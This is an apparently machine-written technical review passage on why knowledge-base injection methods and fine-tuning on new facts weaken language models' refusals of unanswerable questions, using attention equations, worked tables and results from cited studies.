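Another of their experiments comes close to testing refusal, though it wasn't designed to. On a reading-comprehension dataset, they removed the content of every fact in the KB. The overlap between the model's words and the reference answers fell only from 0.55 to 0.51. A refusal would share few words with a reference answer, so the model probably kept answering most of the questions. But some of the overlap may come from stock phrasing, and the result doesn't show how the model would respond if only one fact were missing.

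*TokenMem* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) conflicts more directly with caution, because its goal is to make a model follow whatever passage its operator has stored, even when the passage contradicts what the model learned in training. TokenMem retrieves one passage and reads it through a separate attention step, so the passage doesn't compete with the words of the question. The researchers trained it partly on false passages and rewarded answers those passages supported. On two sets of questions with false passages, the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 with TokenMem followed the passage 69% and 70% of the time, compared with 20% and 52% when the prompt contained a compressed version of the passage.

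This ability is useful when the stored passage corrects outdated knowledge. But the tests were multiple-choice, and the researchers counted any reply without a recognisable choice as wrong, so declining could only lower the score. They did not test what TokenMem does when the retrieved passage doesn't answer the question. A model trained to rely on every passage might handle that case badly, or it might detect that the passage is irrelevant. A good compliance score is little evidence either way, because following a false passage and answering from an irrelevant one are different errors.

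*Prometheus Mind* (Wind, 2026) largely removes the decision to decline from the attention step. The system looks up a fact in a structured memory and adds only that fact to a late layer of a frozen Qwen3 model. In one sample conversation, a user has said that her husband Mark is a doctor but not where he works. When she asks about his workplace, the lookup returns "not found", and the system replies that it has no information about it. The failed lookup explicitly signals that the fact is missing, so the model doesn't have to infer this from weak attention scores. However, this conversation is the only evidence about declining, because Wind's benchmark of 132 cases measures how well the system extracts and retrieves facts.

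## Why attention trained to find facts makes declining harder

In each layer of KBLaM and SR-KI, attention blends the values of the facts it can read. Later layers receive only this blend, with no separate signal for whether a matching fact was found. The model can decline reliably only if the blend is different when no fact answers the question.

Three things could shrink that difference as a KB grows. The larger number of facts can draw attention away from both the question and the correct fact. At least one irrelevant fact is also more likely to match the question by chance. Finally, training can reward the adapters for finding relevant facts but not for recognizing when there are none.

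Researchers have measured crowding and competition from wrong matches in long prompts, and Yu and colleagues found that refusal weakened after attention was supervised. Neither team traced its system's refusal errors to a cause. The explanations of refusal below are mostly inferred from the equations.

### Crowding

For each token of a question, Wang and colleagues compute KBLaM's attention output in a layer as:

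output = (Σ exp(sₘ) vₘ + Σ exp(wᵢ) uᵢ) / (Σ exp(sₘ) + Σ exp(wᵢ))

Here sₘ and vₘ are the score and value of fact m, and the sums over m cover all M facts. The score and value of prompt token i are wᵢ and uᵢ, and the sums over i run up to the current token. Facts and prompt tokens share one denominator, so every added fact takes some weight from the prompt. With 20 prompt tokens and equal scores, 100 facts get 100/120, or 83%, of the attention, and 10,000 facts get 10,000/10,020, or 99.8%.

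The prompt contains the question and any instruction to decline when the answer is missing. With 10,000 triples, the prompt's 20 tokens would together receive 0.2% of the attention. The question wouldn't be lost, because each layer adds its attention output to what a token's vector already holds, but an instruction elsewhere in the prompt would have little influence.

Wang and colleagues foresaw this problem and add a correction to each fact's score:

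sₘ = log C − log M + (query · key) / √D

D is the length of the vectors, and C is a constant that Wang and colleagues set to 100, the largest number of triples in a training example. The correction multiplies each fact's exponential by C/M, so 10,000 facts together weigh as much as 100 would, and their share returns to 83%. They apply it when the model answers questions but not during training. As written, the correction also increases the weight of small KBs. With 10 facts, their share rises from 33% to 83%.

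The correction adds the same amount to every fact's score, so it restores the balance between facts and prompt but doesn't raise the correct fact's score relative to the other facts. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that if scores stay within fixed limits, the weight on each item must shrink towards zero as items are added. It also reports an average gap of 5.69 between the highest and lowest scores in an attention head (one of the parallel comparisons in a layer) when Google's Gemma 2B read about 4,000 tokens of code. The table assumes that the correct fact scores 5.69 higher than the other facts and the 20 prompt tokens, which all have the same score.

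| Share of attention | 100 triples | 10,000 triples, no correction | 10,000 triples, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fact | 71% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Other facts | 24% | 96.9% | 81% |
| Prompt | 5% | 0.2% | 16% |

With the correction, an unanswerable question puts 83% of attention on the facts and 17% on the prompt at every KB size. Attention for an answerable question is very different from this at 100 triples but almost the same at 10,000. A model that has learned to decline when no fact stands out would therefore keep declining unanswerable questions, but would also decline more answerable ones as the KB grows. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in KBLaM, though they did not test whether crowding caused it.

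The real effect is probably weaker than in the table. The widest gap in any Gemma 2B head was 14.78, and a head with that gap would still put more than 99% of its attention on the correct fact with 10,000 triples. KBLaM's answers stayed good with that many, so some of its heads presumably have wide gaps too.

The evidence that crowding harms retrieval is strong, but it comes from other settings. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) reports that as a prompt gets longer, attention on the target text collapses and accuracy falls. The two declines could have a common cause, so experiments that change only how strongly attention favors high-scoring tokens are more informative.

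Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, trained six small attention networks on the card game SET to decide whether two of eight cards on a table completed a set with a card in hand. When the table held 364 cards instead of eight, accuracy averaged 72%. Multiplying the networks' attention scores by eight, without retraining, raised it to 99.7%. The networks had learned to score the cards correctly, but softmax spread the weight over too many of them.

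Language models show a similar effect. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) compares a model's retrieval accuracy with and without scaling its queries by a factor that depends on the logarithm of the input length. At 64,000 tokens, the scaling raised accuracy from 1% to 100% when the prompt hid a single target, and from 0% to 83% when it contained several competing targets. Unlike KBLaM's correction, this scaling widens the gaps between attention scores.

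The language-model tests always had an answer to find. Some of the SET tables held no set, and sharper attention worked there too, but those networks had learned scores that separate a set from a near miss. When no fact in a KB fits and the scores are less reliable, widening the gaps between scores gives more weight to whichever wrong fact scores highest. This remedy for crowding could therefore make declining harder.

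### Chance matches

Even perfectly sharp attention fails if an irrelevant fact scores as high as a correct one would. Suppose that irrelevant facts have independent scores from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and that later layers treat any score above 4 as a match. Each irrelevant fact then has about a 3 in 100,000 chance (0.0000317) of passing as a match. With M irrelevant facts, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.0000317)^M.

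| Irrelevant facts | Median of the highest score | Questions with a score above 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 3.8 | 27% |
| 40,000 | 4.1 | 72% |

A model trained on small KBs has to learn how strong a match must be before it counts, which is similar to a cut-off, though neither system uses an explicit one. To keep false matches at 0.3% with 40,000 facts, the cut-off would have to rise from 4 to about 5.2, and the model would then miss any correct fact that scored between those values. KB growth can therefore lead to invented answers or to over-refusal, depending on where the learned cut-off lies.

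*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) contains a theorem based on the same idea. The theorem assumes that the correct item is present with a limited advantage, and shows that failures increase because adding candidates raises the highest competing score. The paper treats crowding, the growth of softmax's denominator, as a separate cause of failure.

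The two problems also grow at different rates. To match the combined weight of M equally scored wrong facts, a correct fact must outscore each of them by log M, which is 4.6 for 100 facts and 10.6 for 40,000. To beat only the highest-scoring one, it needs a lead that grows roughly with the square root of log M, a result that *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) cites from earlier work. For answerable questions, the problem of chance matches therefore grows more slowly. Unanswerable questions have no correct fact, so a wrong fact only has to match the question well enough.

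The assumption of independent scores is optimistic, because real KBs contain facts about the same people and places. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) calculates from measured scores that each token of a passage resembling the target adds about 340 times as much to softmax's denominator as a token of a passage that doesn't. At that ratio, 40,000 unrelated facts would add about as much as 118 similar ones. The Porto warehouse's address and opening hours could therefore do more to prevent a refusal than thousands of facts about other things, and a small KB full of near matches could make declining harder than a large, varied one.

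In the same experiments, lowering the softmax temperature to 0.9, which sharpens attention slightly, consistently made performance worse. The main obstacle here was similar passages, and sharpening helps only if the correct passage already scores highest, so this result is compatible with the gains from query scaling. Mohsenvand likewise distinguishes attention that is spread too thinly from scores too imprecise to separate close candidates, and finds that sharpening fixes only the first problem.

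Ranking tests on KBs give more direct evidence of false matches, because crowding reduces the weight of all the facts in a head without changing their order. Huang and colleagues trained KBLaM for the usual 20,000 steps and tested it on triples from the emails of the energy company Enron. The correct triple received the most attention for 51% of questions when the KB had 100 triples, 26% when it had 1,000 and 7% when it had 10,000. KBLaM's size correction couldn't have prevented this decline, because it doesn't change the order either.

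AtlasKV, which trains on far more varied facts, did better when it searched every key, but its scores also fell as the KB grew, from 76% to 56% to 27%. Both systems used a small sentence encoder in this test, and Wang and colleagues reported better rankings for KBLaM with a stronger one. Still, the drop shows that wrong facts often outscore correct ones as a KB grows, though it doesn't show how the model responds when every fact is wrong.

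SR-KI's results also suggest that crowding isn't the whole explanation. Each of its layers reads at most 100 entries, so the number of facts competing with the prompt is the same at 1,000 entries as at 40,000. Yet SR-KI had more trouble declining as its KB grew. This may be because a larger KB contains more convincing wrong matches for an unanswerable question. If scores followed the normal distribution above, the 100 selected entries would have an average score of 1.8 when chosen from 1,000 and 3.1 when chosen from 40,000.

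### One-sided training

For a question with J correct entries, the attention loss that SR-KI adds to the usual next-token loss is:

L = −(1/J) Σⱼ log [ exp(aⱼ/T) / Σᵢ exp(aᵢ/T) ]

Here aⱼ is the score of correct entry j, averaged over the question's tokens. The inner sum covers that entry and the highest-scoring wrong entries. The temperature T is 0.05, so dividing by it multiplies every gap between scores by 20. If a correct entry scores 0.1 above a single wrong one, its share is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If they tie, the loss is 0.69.

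An unanswerable question has no correct entries, so J is zero and the formula divides by zero. Yu and colleagues don't say how they handled this. The simplest option would be to leave this loss out for such questions. The model would then learn to decline only from the next-token loss, which rewards it for writing the refusal but does not directly control where its attention goes.

Even for answerable questions, the loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave it unchanged. It trains the adapters to rank the correct entry above the others, but it doesn't set a minimum score for a match, which the model needs to recognize an unanswerable question.

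The selection step is similarly one-sided. It always returns 100 entries, even if none is relevant, and AtlasKV's search also returns a fixed number, 16 by default. The model doesn't have to use these entries, because their scores still determine how much attention they get relative to the prompt. But neither system can return an empty result, which would be the clearest sign that a fact is missing.

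In Yu and colleagues' attention maps, attention spreads across all the entries when a question has no answer, which suggests that the model can still detect a missing fact. The contrast is modest, though. The maps' colour scales reach only 0.14 and 0.18, and attention spread evenly over ten entries would give each one 0.10.

Training for sharp attention could blur this signal in larger KBs. Veličković and colleagues proved that the gaps between scores can't exceed a limit set by the size of the query and key weights and the vectors they multiply. Training that requires wide gaps will therefore tend to enlarge those weights, which may also widen the gaps between the scores of irrelevant entries. In the table's made-up example, nine of the ten entries have equal scores, and the tenth is either a correct fact that scores 1 higher or a near match that scores 0.5 higher.

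| Attention on the tenth entry | Original gaps | Gaps four times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| Correct fact | 23% | 86% |
| Near match, with no correct fact present | 15% | 45% |

After the change, the near match gets almost twice as much attention as the correct fact did before. Attention for the unanswerable question is no longer spread out, and later layers could mistake the near match for an answer. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference* similarly warns that a lower temperature can make a model commit too strongly to a misleading item.

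The next-token loss counteracts this effect, because it penalises the model for answering an unanswerable question. It may have been enough at the training size of 1,000 entries, where SR-KI declined about as well as the version without supervised attention. If so, one-sided training did little harm on its own and mainly made the model more vulnerable to the stronger false matches in larger KBs. This explanation fits the results, but they show only that refusal was weaker after supervised attention and don't identify the cause.

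### What an empty knowledge base rules out

KBLaM freezes the original model's weights, so with no facts loaded, the sums over m in its formula disappear and leave exactly the original model. The same applies to SR-KI. Whatever weakens refusal in these systems must therefore come from the knowledge tokens and the adapters that produce and read them, not from damage to the base weights.

A user can check this by running the original model and the system with an empty KB, always choosing the most likely next token. The replies should be identical. If they aren't, something else has changed, such as the prompt template, the numerical precision, or the base weights through fine-tuning. The code must skip the facts in this test because log M is undefined when M is zero.

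KBLaM's trained refusal works through its knowledge tokens, so emptying the KB removes that refusal and leaves only the original model's behavior. A test with an empty KB therefore doesn't measure how well the trained system declines, and an increase in invented answers on that test would not be a sign of damage.

A small KB of irrelevant facts is a better baseline than an empty one for measuring the effect of size. Yu and colleagues put randomly chosen wrong facts into every layer before the retrieval layer, and SR-KI still got 94% of its IDs right with 1,000 entries, compared with 95% normally. With 10,000 entries, it got 83% right, compared with 78% normally. They suggest that facts in the early layers may act as a trigger for later ones. If so, loading any KB could change how the model responds, and a comparison with an empty KB would mix that change with the effects of size.

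### Tests that would separate the causes

Growing a KB of irrelevant facts from 100 to 10,000 triples shows whether size weakens refusal, but it can't separate the effects of crowding and chance matches, because both increase. Repeating the same 100 facts 100 times isolates crowding, since the KB grows but the highest score stays the same. Adding different facts while using KBLaM's correction roughly isolates chance matches. The correction limits the facts' share of attention, while the new facts make a chance match more likely.

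| Test on unanswerable questions | Result that would point to the cause |
|---|---|
| 100 irrelevant facts, each copied 100 times, no correction | A change in refusal recall points to crowding |
| 10,000 different irrelevant facts, with the correction | A fall in recall points to chance matches |
| Adapters trained with and without the attention loss, same KB | Lower recall with the loss points to one-sided training |

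The copying test should be run without top-k selection, which would fill the 100 places with copies of the best match. Running it with KBLaM's correction switched on also checks the code, because the 10,000 copied entries should then produce the same attention output as the original 100, apart from rounding. Any larger difference means the code has an error.

During both tests of size, the evaluator should record the facts' total share of attention and the highest fact score at each layer. The share is easy to record with Huang and colleagues' version of the formula, which calculates it as a separate number. If refusals fail mainly on questions with a high top fact score, even when the facts' share is steady, chance matches are the more likely cause. A separate run that adds facts about the same subjects as the questions would show how much near matches matter compared with the number of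 facts.

Testing the effect of one-sided training requires comparing three sets of SR-KI adapters: one from before the supervised attention stage, one from after it, and one that goes through the same stage with the attention loss switched off. The third set is needed because that stage also uses more entries per example and trains the adapters for longer. All three sets should use the same selection step and the same size correction. In Yu and colleagues' own comparison, the selection step differed, because SR-KI selected 100 entries while the KBLaM baseline used them all.

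## Why fine-tuning new facts into the weights makes a model answer too readily

KBLaM and SR-KI leave the base weights intact, but fine-tuning changes them, so the model processes every question with altered weights, even questions unrelated to the new facts. In one experiment, training on a single new fact removed three-quarters of a model's refusals, and training on ten removed them all.

### Refusals lost after one to ten new facts

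That experiment comes from Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*. They wrote 21,036 questions from DBpedia, a public database of facts, and asked Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each one with ten different prompts. The model never answered 14,373 of them (68%) correctly, and the researchers treated those facts as unknown to it. They then trained rank-1 LoRA matrices on the feed-forward blocks, using between 1 and 3,000 of the unknown facts in ten passes. Afterwards they asked all 21,036 questions again.

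The facts themselves went in easily. At every size, the trained model recalled at least 98% of them.

| New facts | Questions declined | TruthfulQA accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,189 | 38.2% | 67.7% |
| 1 | 758 | 35.9% | 68.2% |
| 10 | 0 | 30.5% | 61.5% |
| 50 | 0 | 30.6% | 66.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 30.4% | 66.3% |
| 500 | not reported | 29.0% | 64.9% |
| 3,000 | not reported | 29.4% | 57.9% |

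The original model declined 15% of the questions, with replies such as "I couldn't find any information". TruthfulQA contains questions that some people would answer falsely, and MMLU tests knowledge and reasoning. Both are multiple-choice tests, so they show which answer a model picks, not whether it would decline. Most of the drop in the TruthfulQA score came with the first ten facts, as did the loss of refusals.

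When the model stopped declining a question, it rarely gave the right answer instead. After training on ten facts, it always correctly answered 111 questions that it had never answered correctly before. It had originally declined about 21% of those, so only about 23 of the 3,189 refusals turned into reliably correct answers. A few more may have become correct under some of the prompts. When asked where a man called John Bigger died, the original model replied that it couldn't verify this, while a trained version answered "London".

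The model trained on ten facts also gave "Alençon", the name of a French town, as its answer 9,393 times, and the number of different answers it produced fell by half. This alone could explain its missing refusals. But the model trained on 100 facts declined only once, even though it produced a slightly larger number of different answers than the original. Its recall of the new facts and its MMLU score showed little wrong.

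Shen, Qiu and colleagues (*SEAT*, 2025) found a similar loss in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained each model separately on three sets of new facts, two invented and one drawn from news published after the models' training data ended. Before this training, both models declined unfamiliar questions appropriately. After full fine-tuning, human judges found no appropriate refusals in any of the six combinations of model and fact set. After LoRA, the share of appropriate refusals ranged from 0% to 15%.

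One test question asked whose death Kevin Farrell announced on April 21, 2025. The answer is Pope Francis's. Llama 3 couldn't have known this, and the original model replied that it wasn't aware of any such announcement. After training on a set of unrelated invented facts, the fully fine-tuned version answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy", and the LoRA version answered "Ringo Starr's".

### More wrong answers about things the model knew

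Pletenev et al. and Shen et al. counted refusals before or after training on new facts. Most other research on the subject counts wrong answers to questions that the model could previously answer. Naming a manager for the Porto warehouse is a different failure, because the model could not answer that question before training either.

Researchers had long suspected that training a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked the model each question many times, with ten different prompts and some random variation in its answers, and classed a fact as unknown if the right answer never appeared. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts.

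The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and the harm came only as it learned them. A simple equation fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of known facts learned) − 8.3 × (share of unknown facts learned)

The shares are fractions of the whole training set. If half of the set is unknown to the model, it should score 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%, when it has learned only the known half, and about 36.4% once it has learned the other half too. The measured drop for such a set was also about four points, from 43.0% to 38.8%. There was a smaller effect on kinds of questions that were not in the training set.

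Stopping the training early avoided most of the harm, but by then the model had learned only a small fraction of the unknown facts. Early stopping is therefore of little use to a company that wants the facts in the model.

Two years later, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it reliably knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it reliably knew. Accuracy on the test facts rose to 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When they left out the new facts, accuracy stayed stable and ended at 96%, so the new facts caused the loss, not fine-tuning itself. Larger Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern.

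Ordinary training data can have this effect too. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 general instructions, in which facts appear only in passing, and held-out accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak.

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at which questions a model answers less accurately after fine-tuning on new facts. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and main subject of study. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the biographies of 2,000 of them, so these people were known to the model and the other 1,000 were new. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about all four attributes. In the baseline, every question was about a known person. In each variant, the questions about one attribute were about new people instead.

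All the tests covered facts the model had already learned. In an earlier preprint with nearly the same title, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported average drops in accuracy, relative to the baseline, of 56% on the attribute with new facts, 1% on the other three attributes and 9% on a set of real-world questions.

Dang and colleagues also measured how strongly the model attended to the person's name as it began its answer. The more new facts the training set contained, the less the model attended to the name and the more wrong answers it gave. A model that gives the name little attention has to rely on the rest of the question, which is the same whichever person the question is about.

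To test whether changes in attention were a cause, they added a penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their values before training. This greatly reduced the wrong answers on the affected attribute and on the real-world questions. But on the real-world questions, attention to the name fell further with the penalty than without it. Changes in attention therefore seem to contribute to the errors, but the amount of attention on the name only roughly predicts them.

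| Study | What it counted | Does it show lost refusals? |
|---|---|---|
| Pletenev and colleagues | Refusals and correct answers | Yes, though it doesn't separate warranted refusals from over-refusals |
| Shen and colleagues | Appropriate refusals of unfamiliar questions | Yes |
| Gekhman and colleagues | Correct answers, and in one test the share of questions answered | No, because the starting model had no training in declining |
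| Kaplan and colleagues | Correct answers to known questions | No |
| Dang and colleagues | Correct answers to known questions | No |

Researchers have proposed several causes for the wrong answers and tested some of them carefully, but these causes may not explain why the model stops refusing.

### Every training example rewards an answer

A training set made from a knowledge base contains a question and an answer for each fact, and no refusals. Fine-tuning on 40,000 such examples rewards the model 40,000 times for answering, whether or not it had any basis for the answer. The model may learn to always give an answer as well as learning the facts.

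The arithmetic of training suggests that new facts would teach a model to answer too readily faster than familiar facts would. A training step changes the score of each possible next word in proportion to a target minus the word's current probability. The target is 1 for the correct word and 0 for all the others. Suppose the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 70% when asked about an unfamiliar warehouse, but the correct answer starts with another word. The step then lowers the score of "Sorry" in proportion to 0.70. If the model already knows the warehouse and gives "Sorry" only 2%, the step lowers the score in proportion to 0.02. The push against refusing is 35 times as strong for the unfamiliar fact because the model was that much more likely to refuse.

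A test by Gekhman and colleagues supports this explanation. They took a training set in which half of the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers for those facts with "I don't know". The model trained on the original set answered every test question. The model trained on the altered set answered 59% of them when training stopped early and 56% after full training, and 62% of its answers were correct in both cases. The two sets contained the same questions, so the difference must come from the replies the model learned to give.

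One result from Pletenev and colleagues is even stronger evidence for the habit of answering. After training on one new fact, the model still declined 758 questions. When they added ten facts that the model already knew to the training set, it declined none. Both sets fit into a single batch, so the number of weight updates was the same in both runs. Training on familiar facts should only weakly lower the probability of refusal words, so the model may have learned the short question-and-answer format itself, which never includes a refusal. This is only one comparison, though, and adding a single familiar fact had no such effect.

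Results from Becker and colleagues suggest that training on unknown answers isn't the whole problem, and that removing them isn't enough to bring refusals back. They trained a base model on 3,468 ordinary conversations, then asked it for information about 500 varied subjects and 500 people. It declined 2 of the requests about subjects and 4 of those about people. When one method removed claims to which the base model gave a low probability from the training data, the counts were 0 and 3. Another method checked more thoroughly what the model could recall, and refusals rose to 55 and 252. But that method could also replace a reply with a refusal when too little of the reply was left after removing claims, so its training set probably contained examples of declining.

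Low probability is an imperfect sign that a claim is unknown to a model, so the method may have failed just because it left many such claims in place. Even so, these results fit the view that a model must be trained on some refusals to produce them.

### New facts disturb old ones

Kaplan and colleagues compared this explanation with two others. The model might run out of capacity, so that new facts replace old ones, or new facts might disrupt only the old facts that the model represents similarly.

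To separate the three possible causes, they taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the countries of invented places with two kinds of names. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on either kind rewards the model equally for answering and takes up equal room in the model. If the reward or the loss of room were the cause, both kinds should do similar harm.

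With a million new facts, names that resembled real ones lowered held-out accuracy by 39 points, while random codes lowered it by at most 4 points at any size. The researchers then used 10,000 facts and mixed pieces of code into the names. Similarity here is the average cosine similarity between the model's vectors for the invented places and those for real cities, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

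| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss of held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name built from real ones | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Their explanation treats the model's factual knowledge as one large table, like the feed-forward matrix that ROME edits. Each subject has a key vector, and multiplying it by the table gives a score for every possible answer. Training the model to place Bergadena in Greece adds a correction for Bergadena's key. Milan's key points in a similar direction, so the correction also raises the score of Greece for Milan:

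change in Greece's score for Milan = learning rate × (effect of the correction on Greece) × (overlap between the keys of Bergadena and Milan)

Each such change is tiny, but the changes add up. In Kaplan and colleagues' analysis, the total disturbance depends on the number of new facts multiplied by the average squared overlap. By that measure, 10,000 new facts with an overlap of 0.5 disturb an old fact as much as 250,000 with an overlap of 0.1. The model gets the old fact wrong once a competing answer overtakes the right one, so it first loses the facts it held with little confidence. The analysis predicts which facts are affected more, but not by how many points.

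The model's internal vectors for held-out places shifted by about 11% when it learned the name-like facts, but by only 5% when it learned the codes. A form of self-distillation also kept the shift to about 5% and prevented most of the errors. Penalizing changes to the weights helped only when it also impaired learning.

This is good evidence that interference, rather than the habit of answering, causes most of the wrong answers in these experiments. It is much weaker evidence about refusals because, as with MEMIT's accuracy figures, the held-out questions all had answers. A model that had completely lost the ability to decline could still have scored 100%. The model trained on random codes may have lost that ability, since its training examples also all had answers, and nobody tested it on a place absent from its training data.

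Interference could also weaken refusal if unfamiliar names share representations with the new ones. After learning who manages the warehouses in Lisbon and Faro, the model might score one of those managers highly for Porto. Pletenev and colleagues found some such spillover. When they trained on 500 new facts along with familiar ones, some questions went from always right to never right. The model gave an answer from the training set to about a fifth of these.

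Errors can also spread between tasks whose questions are worded similarly. Dang and colleagues trained a model on new facts in one reasoning task, then tested it on variants of that task. Accuracy fell by 17% to 19% on variants with similar wording and by 6% to 7% on variants with different wording. Whether the meaning was the same made little difference. The company should therefore write some of its unanswerable questions in the exact form used for training, such as "Who manages the warehouse in Porto?", because a test with unusual phrasing might underestimate the damage.

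### The signal that a name is unfamiliar

To decline a question about Porto, a model has to detect that it doesn't recognise the subject, and this detection has to lead to a refusal. Researchers have found an internal signal that indicates whether the model recognises the subject and influences whether it refuses.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors down into many simpler features, each a direction in the vector space. Some features were active almost only on names the model knew facts about, and others almost only on names it didn't. The same features distinguished known from unknown names of basketball players, films, songs and cities. For example, "Michael Jordan" activated a known-entity feature, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-entity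 feature.

The researchers then changed these features and tested the model on 100 questions about unknown names, using random features as a comparison. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the 2-billion-weight model decline nearly all the questions, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Altering the weights so that the model could no longer write to that feature greatly reduced its refusals. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced them slightly, and in one example it led the model to invent details about a player who didn't exist. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-weight Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

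These features came from the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions, yet they controlled refusals in the chat version. Chat training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. Anthropic's 2025 work on tracing circuits in Claude describes a related arrangement, in which a circuit for saying "I don't know" is on by default and features for known entities switch it off. The researchers could make Claude invent an answer about an unfamiliar name by artificially activating such features. They suggested that many invented answers arise when a name is just familiar enough to switch the circuit off, but the model has little other information about it.

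Fine-tuning on new facts could break this arrangement in two ways, because each training example pairs an unfamiliar name with a confident answer. The model can fit the example by no longer marking such names as unfamiliar, or by still marking them but answering anyway.

Shen and colleagues found signs of the former. Before training, the final-layer vectors for questions that the model could answer were well separated from those for questions about invented people. After full fine-tuning, the two groups overlapped completely in their plots, and LoRA brought them closer together. They also proved that if small changes in the output scores have only small effects on declining, a model's tendency to decline can't change much unless these vectors move. However, the plots show only a couple of directions in a space with thousands, so the two groups could still be separated in a direction that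 the plots leave out.

There is some evidence that the latter is possible. *Abstention geometry: knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a LessWrong post, reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct represents whether a question has an answer separately from whether it is going to decline. Pletenev and colleagues eliminated refusals in the same model by training it on ten facts. If the model still represented whether a question had an answer, a little training on refusals might have been enough to reconnect that representation to the decision to decline.

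The signal also affects attention, which may link it to the biography experiments. Ferrando and colleagues found that the attention heads that fetch facts about a name attend to it less if the name is unknown, and that strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduces this attention even for famous names. Dang and colleagues saw attention to known names weaken after training on new facts. A fine-tuned model may therefore process familiar names somewhat as it used to process unfamiliar ones, but without declining to answer. Nobody has tested this, since Ferrando and colleagues did not fine-tune their models on new facts and the studies that did have not tracked these features. Measuring the unknown-entity feature before and after training, on names that appear in neither the old facts nor the new ones, would show which part of the mechanism breaks.

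### Whether the number of facts matters more than their unfamiliarity

The number of new facts appears to matter little for refusals beyond the first few. If ten facts are enough to eliminate refusals, adding 40,000 can't reduce them much further. A company therefore probably couldn't preserve its model's refusals by adding only its most important facts, at least with training like that of Pletenev and colleagues.

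Wrong answers depend more on whether the added facts are unfamiliar than on how many there are. Kaplan and colleagues saw no lasting loss of accuracy when they trained a model on 8,000 facts it already knew. Dang and colleagues added the same number of new facts about one attribute, with and without familiar facts about that attribute in the training set. With the familiar facts, accuracy fell slowly until the new facts outnumbered them. Without them, it fell steeply even when there were few new facts. A small set of entirely unfamiliar facts about an attribute can therefore do more harm than a larger set that includes familiar ones, which is also why replaying known facts can help.

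The number of new facts matters if their subjects resemble things the model knows. For example, a staff directory of ordinary names would probably damage existing knowledge more than a catalogue of the same size that identifies products by random codes.

It is not yet known whether unfamiliarity also causes the loss of refusals, because Pletenev and colleagues did not train a model on familiar facts alone. An experiment could test this by fine-tuning three copies of a model that declines well, each on the same number of facts. One copy would learn familiar facts, one new facts about ordinary-looking names, and one new facts about random codes. Each would then answer questions about subjects that none of them had seen. If all three stop declining, the habit of answering is enough to explain the loss. If only the two copies trained on new facts stop, unfamiliarity matters. If only the copy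 trained on ordinary-looking names stops, interference is the likelier cause.

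## Whether refusals of harmful requests weaken as well

Pletenev and colleagues found that their model stopped declining factual questions after training on ten new facts, but they did not test whether it still refused harmful requests. Experiments on models' internal vectors suggest that the two kinds of refusal share only part of a mechanism, so a test of one may not cover the other.

### What the two kinds of refusal share

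In their September 2026 comparison, Son and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, each in its original chat version and in a version they had trained further to refuse two kinds of question. The first kind asks for something the model can't know, such as a fictional person's phone number, and the second asks for something harmful or private. The researchers used 213 sets of four questions. Each set contains one question of each kind, and each of these has a similarly worded partner that the model should answer.

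At each layer, the researchers calculated one direction that represents knowledge refusals and one that represents safety refusals. Each direction is the model's average internal vector for the questions it should refuse minus the average for their answerable partners. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models, an angle of 37 to 46 degrees.

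This agreement peaks in the first half of the network, and the differences become large only in the last few layers. There, knowledge refusals favour words such as "presently", while safety refusals favour words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude that a model first decides to refuse and then specifies the reason.

The overlap is lopsided. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal vectors, to separate harmful requests from their harmless counterparts. Applied unchanged to the knowledge questions, it was right 80% to 86% of the time. A probe trained on the knowledge questions was right about harmful requests only 58% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Damage to the shared part should therefore weaken both kinds of refusal, but a model could lose the signal that a name is unfamiliar and still refuse harmful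 requests.

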